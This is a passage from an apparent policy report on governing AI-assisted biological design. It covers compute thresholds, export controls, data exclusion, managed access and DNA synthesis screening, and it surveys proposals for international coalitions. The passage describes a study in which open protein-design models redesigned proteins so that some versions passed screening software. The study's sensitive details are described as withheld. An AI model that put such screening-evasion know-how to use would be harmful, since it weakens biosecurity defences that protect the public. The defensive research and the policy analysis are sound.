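6 × 40 billion × 81 million ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations

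That is about one five-thousandth of the threshold. Even a hundred passes would leave the total some 50 times below it.

A regulator could add the original training to the total, but then every adapted version of Evo 2 would exceed 10²³ operations, whether it was adapted to study crop genes or human viruses. The total also wouldn't show whether developers had excluded dangerous data. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect people, and including them would have barely changed the total. Two models could therefore have almost identical totals but very different potential for misuse.

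Compute is still useful as a first filter because it is easy to estimate and a developer knows it before training begins. The Johns Hopkins Center thinks a very small number of biological models should undergo government evaluation alongside the leading general models. A threshold near 10²³ operations could help officials find some of these biological models. Officials would also need to include models of any size trained on hazardous data, and they should base any licence requirement on tests of what the model can do.

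### When controls get in the way of safety tests

Export controls can interfere with tests of whether a model is dangerous. American rules treat the release of controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. If an American tester in San Francisco shows a Canadian colleague a hazardous answer from a model, the law may treat this as an export to Canada.

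Bloomfield and colleagues explain that two sets of rules can apply. The dual-use rules require no licence for many biological transfers to nationals of Australia Group countries. The much stricter military rules require permission for transfers to almost any foreign national, including Canadian, British and Australian citizens. Permission can take a month or more, but AI companies often want to finish their tests within weeks. A company can wait, exclude foreign experts or risk breaking the law. American testers might also worry that asking a model for help with a weapon breaches a separate ban on supporting weapons programmes, though Bloomfield and colleagues think such a request should not breach it.

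OpenAI raised the problem with the White House in October 2025 and asked for a general authorisation to run such tests. OpenAI has a commercial interest in lighter rules, and Bloomfield and colleagues mostly give examples of legal risks and do not count the tests that companies delayed or abandoned. But their explanation of the law is convincing, and it would also apply to the makers of design tools. If those makers' weights also needed a licence, a foreign government's testing institute might have to wait before examining a model at all.

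This problem is relatively easy to solve. Both American agencies can already approve repeated transfers to named foreign experts over several years. Bloomfield and colleagues want clear guidance, faster reviews, and exemptions for approved organisations that screen their staff, keep records and accept audits. The United States could make these changes without other countries' consent.

They also see a benefit in the existing rules. If a public model gave controlled information to a foreign user, its developer might be responsible for an unlicensed export. This gives the developer a reason to test the model before release, although the same rules can make the testing harder.

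### Disagreement among members and action by one country

Members of the Australia Group may not agree on a control for AI models soon. Brockmann lists obstacles including technical features that are still changing, disagreement about the risk, and fear of losing economic opportunities. The group also meets at most twice a year. He still considers it the most consistent export control regime at agreeing on list changes, partly because its members have similar outlooks and do not include Russia.

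The United States controlled laboratory instruments without waiting for the Australia Group. Acting alone is quicker and can lead to a wider agreement, as happened with the 2021 software. One respondent to the software proposal argued for joint controls from the start because they are more effective and burden American companies less. This argument is stronger for model weights, because a foreign buyer who cannot get an American model can often download another from elsewhere, whereas a specialised instrument may have few manufacturers outside the United States.

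Even if all Australia Group members agreed on controls, these would not bind China, which is not a member and is one of the two leading developers of biological models. Brockmann also worries that the growing number of controls by single countries or small coalitions will divide technical discussions and spread officials too thinly. Proposals for a new supplier group on AI would have to address that concern.

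### The charge of discrimination

The argument that supplier groups discriminate against outsiders predates AI. Non-aligned countries objected to the Australia Group's controls during the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the dispute over transfers under the Biological Weapons Convention continues. China has recently taken the issue to the UN General Assembly, which adopted Chinese-sponsored resolutions on "peaceful uses" of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. According to Brockmann, many countries saw the resolutions as criticising supplier groups for denying others the benefits of science. He also thinks the resolutions attracted support from countries with wider grievances about sanctions and particular licence refusals.

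The votes only partly followed membership of the Australia Group. Every member voted against the resolutions or abstained, and India, which joined in 2018, abstained all three times. Kazakhstan, which had formally promised to follow the group's rules but had not joined, voted in favour each time. A country can evidently find the control lists useful and still object to how a small group writes them.

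Critics have good grounds for the charge. Members meet in private, admit newcomers only by consensus, and write rules that affect countries that have no vote. They have admitted only two countries since 2007, Mexico and India. Membership also makes trade easier. The Bureau of Industry and Security told respondents in 2021 that exports of the new software to Australia Group countries would generally need no licence, while exports to many other countries would need one.

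Members reply that their lists are public, that their guidelines forbid obstructing trade that could not contribute to weapons, and that the Biological Weapons Convention obliges them to prevent harmful transfers. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 also requires every country, including the group's critics, to have export controls. These are good arguments for having export controls, but they do not explain why some countries with advanced controls have no say in the group's rules. Brockmann says Singapore and the Philippines could probably apply for membership or promise to follow the rules.

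The 2025 American measures may make the group harder to defend. In *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the instrument rule by citing "national security and foreign policy interests", which cover much more than preventing biological weapons. Brockmann notes that governments increasingly use export controls for economic competition. An excluded country will find it hard to tell whether officials refused a licence to prevent a weapon or to protect a commercial lead.

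### What scientists outside the group would lose

If governments licensed model weights the way they license the 2021 software, Marc Güell's laboratory in Barcelona would probably not need a licence, because Spain belongs to the Australia Group. A similar laboratory in Brazil, Indonesia or Kenya probably would, so the burden would fall mainly on countries that had no vote on the rule.

Officials could still approve most of these requests under a licence requirement. Remote access on a secure server could also help, but countries apply export rules differently to software and technology shared through cloud services. One government might ignore remote use of a developer's model while another treats some of the results as controlled exports. If governments interpreted the rules the same way, it would help legitimate scientists without weakening any control.

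Smith and colleagues suggest that AI could help exporters and officials classify items, check recipients and process applications as software and technology transfers increase. This could shorten the wait for routine cases, though officials would still have to decide whether to trust a little-known institute.

### Reforms proposed by SIPRI researchers

In a 2025 paper, SIPRI researcher Kolja Brockmann makes proposals to address weaknesses in the Australia Group's membership, openness and legitimacy. The 2026 paper he co-wrote with Smith considers how digital tools could help countries carry out the controls they already have.

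| Proposal | Problem it addresses | Likely effect on design tools |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit more countries to follow the group's rules, and explain what they gain (Brockmann) | Few outsiders have made a formal commitment | More countries would apply any future control |
| Publish guidance, including on electronic transfers and for start-ups (Brockmann) | Governments and exporters interpret the rules differently | Could clarify when sharing weights or offering remote access counts as an export |
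| Explain the limits of lists and the value of catch-all controls (Brockmann) | Lists change slowly | Could cover unpublished weights when officials suspect a weapons purpose |
| Use AI to classify items and process licences (Smith and colleagues) | Officials face more transfers and more complex rules | Quicker decisions, but no wider coverage |
| Include digital skills and tools in aid under the Biological Weapons Convention (Smith and colleagues) | Poorer countries may lack these systems | More countries could enforce controls and process requests |

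Brockmann's proposal on guidance would probably help most in the short term, because members would not have to agree on which models are dangerous and countries outside the group could use the guidance too. A small university team that keeps its weights private may not realise that sending them to a suspicious buyer abroad could require a licence even though the weights are not on any control list.

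Recruitment has improved since Brockmann wrote, and in 2025 Albania and Montenegro joined Kazakhstan in promising to follow the group's rules. But these countries get no vote, so recruiting more of them would spread the controls without answering the charge of discrimination. Brockmann also suggests that the group eventually invite emerging economies with active biotechnology industries and mature export controls to seek full membership. That would answer the charge better, though each new member could block decisions. Admitting China would extend the controls to far more models than admitting any other country, but all current members would have to agree.

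## Voluntary limits by model developers and DNA suppliers

Treaties and export controls depend on governments. In the meantime, scientists, companies and funders have set their own limits on AI models and on the synthetic DNA used to build what the models design. The limits on models are still almost entirely voluntary. A few DNA suppliers began screening orders in the early 2000s, and screening has gradually become a condition of federal research funding in the United States.

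### What protein designers promised in 2024

In March 2024 more than 90 scientists who use AI to design proteins published a joint set of principles and commitments. They promised to avoid research likely to do more harm than good, look for risks in their own tools, report worrying practices, and buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The signatories included David Baker, who shared that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design.

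The promise about DNA is the most concrete, because a university could check it against its invoices. It was also easy to make, since the large suppliers already screened orders. The text does not oblige anyone to withhold a model, and nobody monitors or penalises the signatories. They also signed as individuals, so their universities and companies are not bound.

Still, the scientists had accepted a rule in principle before the US government imposed it on many of them, which may have made it easier to impose.

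### Leaving data out and grading what remains

Excluding data from training goes further than a promise because it changes the model. The developers of Evo 1 and Evo 2 left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of the training data, and Evo 2 performed poorly on those viruses in their tests. EvolutionaryScale removed viral sequences and some toxins from the training data for the small, openly released version of its protein model ESM3.

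Excluding certain viruses from the training data is the only one of the main safeguards that is compatible with open weights. Phage researchers lose nothing they need, but the model is weak on the viruses that vaccine researchers study. The exclusion can also be weakened after release, and since each developer chooses whether to adopt it, another group can train a similar model without excluding anything.

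Funders and governments could instead control access to biological data. Doni Bloomfield and his colleagues proposed this in *Science* in 2026, with five levels modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Most biological data would remain open. Access rules would be stricter for more hazardous data, and only vetted scientists working on secure computers could use data at the highest level.

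Grading has a practical advantage over regulating models. A small team can train a model without anyone's permission, but useful measurements of what viruses do come from laboratories with money, equipment and safety permits, and a funder can attach conditions to a grant before the work begins.

Restricting access to biological data would do little about data that are already public, since people have copied them many times. It would mainly affect new measurements, so it would matter more if future models need better data, as Epoch AI expects, than if existing databases are enough. Officials would also have to grade a dataset before anyone knew what a model could learn from it. They would either restrict ordinary virology by being too cautious or release hazardous results, irreversibly, by being too lenient.

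### Managed access in practice

NTI has done much of the design work on managed access. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes two stages of this work. In 2024, NTI recommended that developers screen the inputs and outputs of design tools and attach a signed record to each design so that others could trace it. A later framework bases the strictness of access controls on the tool's risk and the user's verified legitimacy, and treats these controls as the foundation for the other safeguards.

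NTI presented these measures as pilots to explore. Ali and colleagues knew of no published system that implemented them, so they built one. Their software checks a plan for editing the human genome and allows it, refuses it or sends it to a person for review. It leaves checking for pathogen sequences to the DNA suppliers, so it demonstrates the mechanism on a related problem.

AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, gives some idea of how managed access works for a model that scientists badly want. Google DeepMind announced it in May 2024 but offered only a limited web service. Many scientists protested that they could not check or build on the work, and in November the company released the code and let academics apply for the weights. By then other groups had begun publishing similar models, some free for anyone to use. DeepMind had commercial as well as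 safety reasons for its restrictions, so this is an imperfect test. But the restrictions delayed wider access by months at most, and the company lost some goodwill among the scientists whose cooperation a safety rule would need.

### How many tools have safeguards

An Epoch AI survey published in January 2025 covered 375 biological AI models and found safeguards of any kind in about 3%. In Epoch AI's later and much larger database, the share was 1.4%, excluding the leading language models. The two samples differ, so the figures do not show that safeguards became rarer. Such surveys can also count only documented safeguards, so they would miss a team that left out some data without saying so.

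Many of these tools predict things that no one could use to hurt anybody, so safeguards on them would waste effort. A low percentage of tools with safeguards is therefore not alarming in itself. Its significance depends on which tools are hazardous.

In their 2025 risk index, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe identified 1,107 tools, picked 57 of the most advanced across eight categories, and rated each for how much it could contribute to misuse and how mature and available it was. Thirteen fell into the group of greatest concern, and eight of those were fully open, which is the source of the 61.5% that Chan and colleagues report.

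The 23% share (13 of 57) doesn't apply to all 1,107 tools, because the researchers chose the most advanced ones. The ratings also depend on expert judgment about misuse that nobody has attempted. Even so, the problem looks more manageable in the index than in the surveys. A government or funder could start with a dozen or so tools, although limits on access would come too late for the eight that are fully open.

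### How DNA suppliers began to screen

DNA suppliers that screen orders compare each ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a worrying match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the screening of DNA orders to two events. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the American supplier Blue Heron agreed to try software that checked orders against a list of dangerous agents. In 2002, scientists in New York reported that they had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA without starting from a live virus. In 2004, the Harvard biologist George Church proposed that suppliers screen every order and that a central clearing house look for related orders placed with other suppliers.

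DNA suppliers also had commercial motives. In 2006 a reporter from *The Guardian* ordered a short, harmless fragment of the smallpox genome for delivery to a house in London, and suppliers could see that a scandal would damage their business. That summer seven of them formed a consortium, partly to prevent misuse and partly to lobby for sensible rules before Congress passed bad ones. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually stopped functioning.

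The next attempt nearly led suppliers to compete by lowering their screening standards. In 2009 a group of German suppliers was finishing a code of conduct that had human experts examine doubtful orders. Two larger companies, one of them also German, then announced a cheaper system that checked orders automatically against a fixed list, without expert review. Critics said it would catch less, and the two companies withdrew it within months. That November they and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose common protocol many of the largest suppliers still follow.

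The US government adopted the industry's approach as voluntary guidance in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010). Officials had preferred guidance because they could update it as the science advanced and would not need a new regulator. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, made the same case for "soft" governance, arguing that regulations are slow to write and hard to change.

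The record does not support the claim that voluntary guidance can be updated faster than legislation. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) revised guidance that was then thirteen years old.

### Why the suppliers asked for law

Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it can win customers. It became harder to fund as DNA got cheaper, because each sale left less money to pay an expert. Gammack, writing as the head of a DNA company, predicts in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that "someone will eventually decide that the money matters more". He wants binding national standards with real penalties.

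EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biologists from universities, companies and government, also strongly supported comprehensive and verifiable screening. In June 2026 an open letter called on Congress to make screening compulsory. FAI, a think tank, helped organise the letter, and its *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories, along with leaders of American DNA companies. The AI companies risked little by signing, since the duties would fall on another industry. The DNA companies were asking for duties on themselves, although a large supplier that already screens would gain from a rule that raised its competitors' costs.

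Model developers have no comparable reason to want a law. Most are university groups that give their tools away, so they have no customers to lose to a less careful rival. They compete for citations and users, and releasing their tools openly helps them gain both.

### Orders that resemble nothing on the list

In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of whether AI could defeat screening that relies on comparison with known sequences. Working only on computers, they found that freely available protein-design models could redesign proteins of concern so that some versions passed the screening software. They did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. The team worked with four companies on fixes that improved detection. *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, in Hindustan Times, says the companies released them before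 the paper appeared.

The researchers also kept the most sensitive details out of the paper and, with the journal's agreement, put them under managed access. Scientists who need them must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a Geneva organisation, which checks who they are and why they are asking.

The repair will need repeating as design tools improve. Some specialists want suppliers to screen sequences by what they would do, regardless of what they resemble. The 2024 US framework was due to move in that direction on 13 October 2026, but eleven days earlier Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to do it. Suppliers told to refuse dangerous functions need someone to define them. They also face Hanke's question about how to judge an invented virus,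 and have to answer it while a customer waits.

### The American rules of November 2026

A federal advisory board recommended in December 2006 that the government tie research funding to the use of DNA suppliers that screen orders. The government did so in April 2024 through the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), issued by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The framework relied mainly on suppliers to declare that they complied. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they took eighteen months.

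The replacement, issued on 5 November 2026, makes buyers responsible. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from approved suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what a supplier must do to be approved:

- pass every order of 50 letters or more through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
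- check who its customers are
- report flagged orders to the authorities
- keep records for at least eight years

NIST will also write the standards, maintain the method for deciding which sequences are of concern, and test suppliers by trying to get past their checks. The health department will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

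This policy improves on self-declaration, but it is not a law covering the whole market. Private laboratories that take no federal money can still buy from any supplier. These laboratories and other non-federal funders account for an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A later president can also rewrite the policy.

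*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Science* report, gives three specialists' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move to verified screening but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worried about buyers who divide an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules cover only new benchtop machines, so people could still misuse the many that already exist. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back but doesn't require it.

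Two bills in Congress would cover all gene synthesis companies. The Senate version, introduced in January 2026, would have the Commerce Department require them to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in its next term.

### Europe, Britain and the reach of the American market

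The European Union has proposed the broadest rule of any large market. Its draft Biotech Act, published in December 2025, would apply to every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU, whoever the customer is. National authorities would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5% of a company's annual global revenue. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) gives 2027 as the expected year of adoption. Britain published thorough guidance in October 2024, but compliance is voluntary and is not a condition of funding.

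| Measure | Who must comply | What gives it force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2010 and 2023 | Nobody | Voluntary | The 2026 policy will replace parts of it |
| US framework, 2024 | Federally funded buyers | Loss of funding; suppliers vouch for themselves | Replaced in November 2026 |
| US policy, 2026 | Federally funded buyers | Loss of funding; NIST verifies screening | Full force in October 2027 |
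| US Senate bill, 2026 | All gene synthesis companies | Federal law | Pending |
| British guidance, 2024 | Nobody | Voluntary | In use |
| EU Biotech Act | All businesses selling or making synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Audits and fines | Proposed; adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand Gene Technology Bill | Private and public sector | National law | Stalled in early 2026 over its provisions on genetically modified organisms |

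No treaty links these measures. Mehta and Hopkins argue that trade can partly substitute for one, because American customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA and a foreign supplier that wants their business has to screen. They think American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. That estimate assumes suppliers will screen all their customers once they have paid for a screening system. Many probably will, but the November policy doesn't require it, and a company that sells only to private or local buyers has no American business to lose by not screening.

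China has no national screening rules, although its large suppliers BGI and Tsingke belong to the industry consortium and say they follow its protocol. Coverage elsewhere is thin. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers. The paper attributes this mostly to governments never having considered the subject, and less to opposition. These governments may be easier to persuade than those that object to export controls, since screening denies them nothing and their own suppliers would apply it.

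The funder Sentinel Bio has set targets for 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) calls for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If there are 700 suppliers, 80% would still leave as many as 140 that don't screen, so another target is that nobody should easily be able to tell which suppliers those are. That target is hard to reconcile with a public list of approved suppliers, which honest laboratories need to obey the American rules.

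### Whether to control the DNA or the model

Many biosecurity specialists prefer to focus on DNA synthesis because this interferes less with science. A rule on synthesis would have applied to the 285 phage genomes that King's team had synthesised, but not to the team's computer work. A licence requirement for the model would have applied before the team generated any sequences, and to every other user, including those who never meant to make anything. Screening synthesis orders also leaves developers free to publish their models, so laboratories in poorer countries can keep using them.

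Another argument against broad limits on design tools is that they would make work harder for defenders, who need the same models. The Microsoft team used open protein-design tools to find the weakness in screening software, and screening by function will probably depend on models that predict function.

The objection to relying on screening alone is that it has too many gaps. Some suppliers don't screen, old benchtop machines will keep running for years, and Gronvall notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch. Screening also does almost nothing to restrain governments, because a state weapons programme can make its own DNA or tell a domestic supplier to fill the order. It is therefore weakest against the states that most worry the Biological Weapons Convention's members.

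The first argument is stronger for individuals and small groups, though. Money and legislation can narrow the gaps in supplier coverage with fairly little burden on honest customers, whereas no one can recall model weights once they are published. But legislation can't ensure that suppliers recognise every threat. They can stop only what their software identifies as dangerous, and better design tools will produce more sequences that resemble nothing known. That is a good reason to also limit models and data, but only the few that could help someone design such an agent. Excluding or grading hazardous data would reduce the number of unfamiliar threats that suppliers have to recognise.

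### The call not to build mirror-image bacteria

The case of mirror-image bacteria shows that scientists can agree not to make something when it is defined clearly enough. The molecules of life are left- or right-handed, like gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks and DNA uses right-handed ones, and a mirror-image bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and it is probably at least a decade away.

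In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the *Science* paper *Confronting risks of mirror life* that a bacterium built from mirror-image molecules might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They recommended that nobody create one and that funders refuse to support attempts to do so. Several of them had been working towards mirror-image cells themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up that research.

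The 38 scientists asked for much less than a restriction on design tools would. Their request covered only mirror-image cells, which did not exist and which only a few well-funded laboratories could hope to build. There was no industry to compensate or published file to recall. The request would also do little to hold back medicine. Mirror-image molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living mirror-image cell, and the scientists wanted that work to continue.

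Scientists disagree about where research should stop. Mirror-image versions of the machinery that cells use to make proteins would help chemists produce those drugs, but would also be a step toward making a mirror-image bacterium. The agreement has not yet been seriously tested, since nobody could break it today even if they wanted to.

A biological design tool differs from mirror life in almost every respect. It already exists in many copies, thousands of scientists use it, and the capability that makes it useful to them can be the one that causes concern. The mirror-life pledge would be a better precedent for a narrower request, such as that nobody use AI to design new viruses that infect people. Inglesby and Hanke have proposed a similar limit for all eukaryotic viruses. Their proposal would sacrifice more useful research than the mirror-life pledge, because some gene therapy depends on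 such viruses, but a funder could understand and apply it without waiting for a law.

### What the AIxBio Global Forum does

Most of these efforts began when someone brought competitors or strangers together. NTI does this for AI and biology through its AIxBio Global Forum, which gathers AI developers, biologists, DNA companies and policy specialists from many countries. The Forum chooses the questions, finds people who can answer them, and publishes what they agree on, but it has no power to make rules.

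In the autumn of 2024, for example, it held online meetings of two working groups, one on safeguards for design tools and the other on spotting and measuring risks. More than 50 experts took part, according to Teran, in *NTI bio Advances International Dialogue on AI Biosecurity*. The first group discussed a standard record that a design tool could attach to its output to give a DNA supplier some idea of what the user was trying to do. It also concluded that screening would have to consider a protein's structure and likely function. The second group wanted standard ways to test models, and outsiders to do some of the testing.

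The Forum's most visible product is its July 2025 statement on biosecurity risks. NTI lists signatories from Tsinghua and Tianjin universities in China, institutes in India, Nigeria, South Korea and Singapore, Anthropic, and the DNA company Twist Bioscience. George Church also signed, two decades after he proposed screening every DNA order. Few government meetings on this subject could get Chinese and American specialists to sign the same text.

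They signed only for themselves, however, and the statement requires very little of them. It describes the dangers and calls on governments, industry and others to develop safeguards, but it doesn't name any model to withhold or dataset to restrict. It probably would not have drawn such a wide range of signatures if it had. Many of the Forum's members also write or fund the proposals, so agreement within it is weaker evidence of wider support than the list of countries suggests.

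Its technical work may be more useful than its statements. A record attached to a design will help only if toolmakers write it in a form that DNA suppliers can read, and the two groups have had little reason to talk. A convenor can get them to agree on a format, though it can't make anyone use it.

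## Proposals for a coalition on AI and biology

NTI's Forum can help experts find common ground, but only governments can make rules that bind a developer or a DNA supplier. The 189 members of the Biological Weapons Convention may not agree on such rules for years. Several groups have therefore proposed that a smaller number of governments act first, or that the leading AI countries take charge. Most of these proposals don't specify what would happen to a government that broke its promise.

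### Building on groups that already exist

Shortly before the Convention's Ninth Review Conference in 2022, the online magazine Think Global Health (2022) argued for a "plan B", predicting that Russia would stop the conference from reaching consensus. The prediction was too pessimistic, since the conference set up the Working Group, but Russia has since blocked the annual meetings.

According to the article, other countries shared the blame with Russia. In 2011 Spain, Greece and Portugal went back on a promise to support a larger secretariat, and five other countries, including India and China, blocked modest improvements. In 2016 Iran's last-minute objections prevented any substantive decision.

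Plan B relies on "minilateralism", which means bringing together the smallest number of countries that can have the greatest effect on a problem. The countries start informally, then admit new members and raise their standards as they make progress. Several existing groups could take this on. The Global Health Security Agenda, which has more than 70 members, matches donors with countries that want better public health services and safer laboratories. A group of regulators from 11 countries meets to compare rules on laboratory safety and security. The Global Partnership, which pays for projects to counter weapons of mass destruction, has funded more than 311 projects worth over $1.6 billion since 2016, according to Littlewood and Lentzos.

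These groups would promote ISO 35001, an international standard for managing biological risks in laboratories. Donors would help laboratories in poorer countries adopt it, and the 11 regulators could audit them through peer review. The standard suits this purpose because it requires laboratories to keep records that outsiders can check.

The plan was written for laboratories and does not mention AI, but governments could adapt it. They could agree on how a developer should assess a biological model before publishing its weights, and let their regulators review one another's work. Such a standard would regulate developers' procedures, so governments would not first have to agree on a list of forbidden models. The difficulty is that a university team with a new protein model usually has no regulator, unlike most laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

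The Strategist, an Australian policy journal, published a similar proposal in August 2025. Australia would lead on AI as it did on chemical exports in the 1980s, beginning with its own laws. It would complete the mandatory rules for high-risk and general-purpose AI that it was preparing in 2024, require companies to report serious incidents, and consider rules on DNA synthesis. It would then press the Australia Group to prioritise AI, and raise the subject under the biological, chemical and nuclear treaties.

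This plan is realistic because the Australia Group already exists. But in the 1980s, governments had learned from the investigation of Iraq's chemical weapons what to license and where it came from. Australia lacks that advantage now because nobody has traced an attack to a biological design tool. The domestic rules would also do little about most of these tools, which are not general-purpose models and come from outside Australia.

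### What scientists and campaigners have asked for

In April 2026, AI scientists from several countries met at the Royal Society in London for the fifth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series founded by Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Participants signed a statement saying that they want all states to commit to preventing AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, and that the United States and China have a particular responsibility for coordination. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full statement.

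Their requests on biology are fairly specific:

- Only validated users, such as researchers at vetted institutions, should have access to the most dangerous AI capabilities and datasets until defences improve.
- Developers of leading open-weight models should filter hazardous biology out of the training data.
- The leading AI countries should develop their own ability to test models, with levels of oversight similar to those for laboratories.
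- Governments should make synthesis screening mandatory and coordinate their rules, as an immediate priority.

The signatories go further on cyberattacks. They want governments and developers to set capability thresholds, backed by a "legal compact", that would trigger tests and delay a model's release. They don't ask for a compact on biology, probably because they expect serious cyberattacks within a year and think biological misuse will take longer. But one of their arguments for delaying a release is that nobody can recall open weights, which is equally true of biological models. They also urge governments to prepare before dangerous capabilities emerge, and a slower threat leaves more time to negotiate.

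The statement is mainly about terrorists, criminals and lone individuals. Rival governments can agree on this threat more easily because they can promise to keep a dangerous model away from terrorists without opening their own laboratories to inspectors. However, the promise does not cover state weapons programmes.

INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), submitted at the Convention's December 2025 meetings, comes closer to addressing design tools. INHR is a non-governmental organisation that helps run a dialogue on military AI among Americans, Chinese and others. A working group on biology produced the 20 recommendations. Fourteen organisations endorsed them, including St Petersburg State University, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an Indian military institute.

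INHR's recommendations explicitly cover biological models as well as general-purpose ones. It advises governments to consider when to limit access to a model's code, training data and weights, for example if its developers trained it on large amounts of sensitive biological data, and whether to make safety practices compulsory where competition keeps companies from adopting them voluntarily. It also warns testers not to confirm a model's abilities by building something dangerous in a laboratory, and suggests safe substitutes.

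Almost every recommendation asks governments to consider, explore or develop something, which helps to explain how organisations from four rival powers could endorse the same list. For example, governments would hold international talks to "investigate" possible agreements. A more useful suggestion is that each government name an institution that others can contact about AI and biology. This would cost little and would not require agreement on which models are dangerous.

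The Global Call for AI Red Lines is much more ambitious. It began at the UN in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, including 10 Nobel laureates, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). It now has over 300. All four founders of the London dialogues signed it, as did George Church and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW. The campaign calls on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that they will never permit.

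One of the campaign's examples is a ban on deploying AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction" or violate the biological and chemical weapons treaties. The campaign does not endorse this or any other specific ban, and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Many protein models could facilitate a weapon in some small way, so a broad reading would cover tools that vaccine researchers use every day, while a narrow reading might cover only tools built for a weapon. It is also unclear whether publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it.

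The campaign has the most complete enforcement plan. A treaty would harmonise the rules, national regulators would license and audit advanced AI systems, and an international body would verify compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Negotiations could begin with a joint ministerial statement from willing states or an invitation from the UN General Assembly. The organisers held six workshops in the campaign's first six months and report that participants in every one raised the topic of weapons of mass destruction. The participants still have to agree on a rule.

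| Proposal | Who would join | Main promise on biology | What would hold them to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Global Health, 2022 | A few capable governments, then others | A common standard for laboratories | Audits and peer review |
| The Strategist, 2025 | Australia, then the Australia Group | Domestic AI rules; priority for AI in the group | National law and export licences |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | Willing states at first | Possibly a ban on AI that facilitates weapons | A treaty, regulators and a verification body |
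| INHR, 2025 | Any government | To consider limits on some models; synthesis screening | National law, if a government passes any |
| London statement, 2026 | All states, led by the United States and China | Access for validated users only; mandatory screening | Not specified for biology |

### No treaty text, and little to campaign with

None of these proposals includes a draft treaty on biological design tools, and none mentions a state or campaign that has put one forward. Someone may have circulated a draft privately or with little publicity, but a public campaign on the scale of those against landmines or autonomous weapons would be hard to miss.

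Such a campaign would have no victims to speak for it, since there is no confirmed case of a human pathogen designed by AI. Survivors of natural epidemics could describe the harm a pandemic does, but they couldn't attribute their illness to AI. For now, the people with the most direct stake in design tools are patients who hope for new medicines, and opponents of a ban could invite them to testify.

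A coalition on AI and biology would also have no physical weapon to show people. Campaigners against landmines could show a minister a mine and later count how many a government had destroyed. A hazardous model is a file that looks like any other, and a government that deleted its copy could not prove that no others existed.

There is also no agreed demand. The London signatories want dangerous capabilities limited to validated users, which rules out open weights for those models. They also want developers of open-weight models to filter the training data, so they accept that some developers will publish weights. Inglesby and Hanke want scientists to stop using AI to design viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi. INHR asks governments to consider when limits might be appropriate. Inglesby and Hanke's demand is the easiest to campaign on, but it restricts what scientists do with the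 models and would leave the models available.

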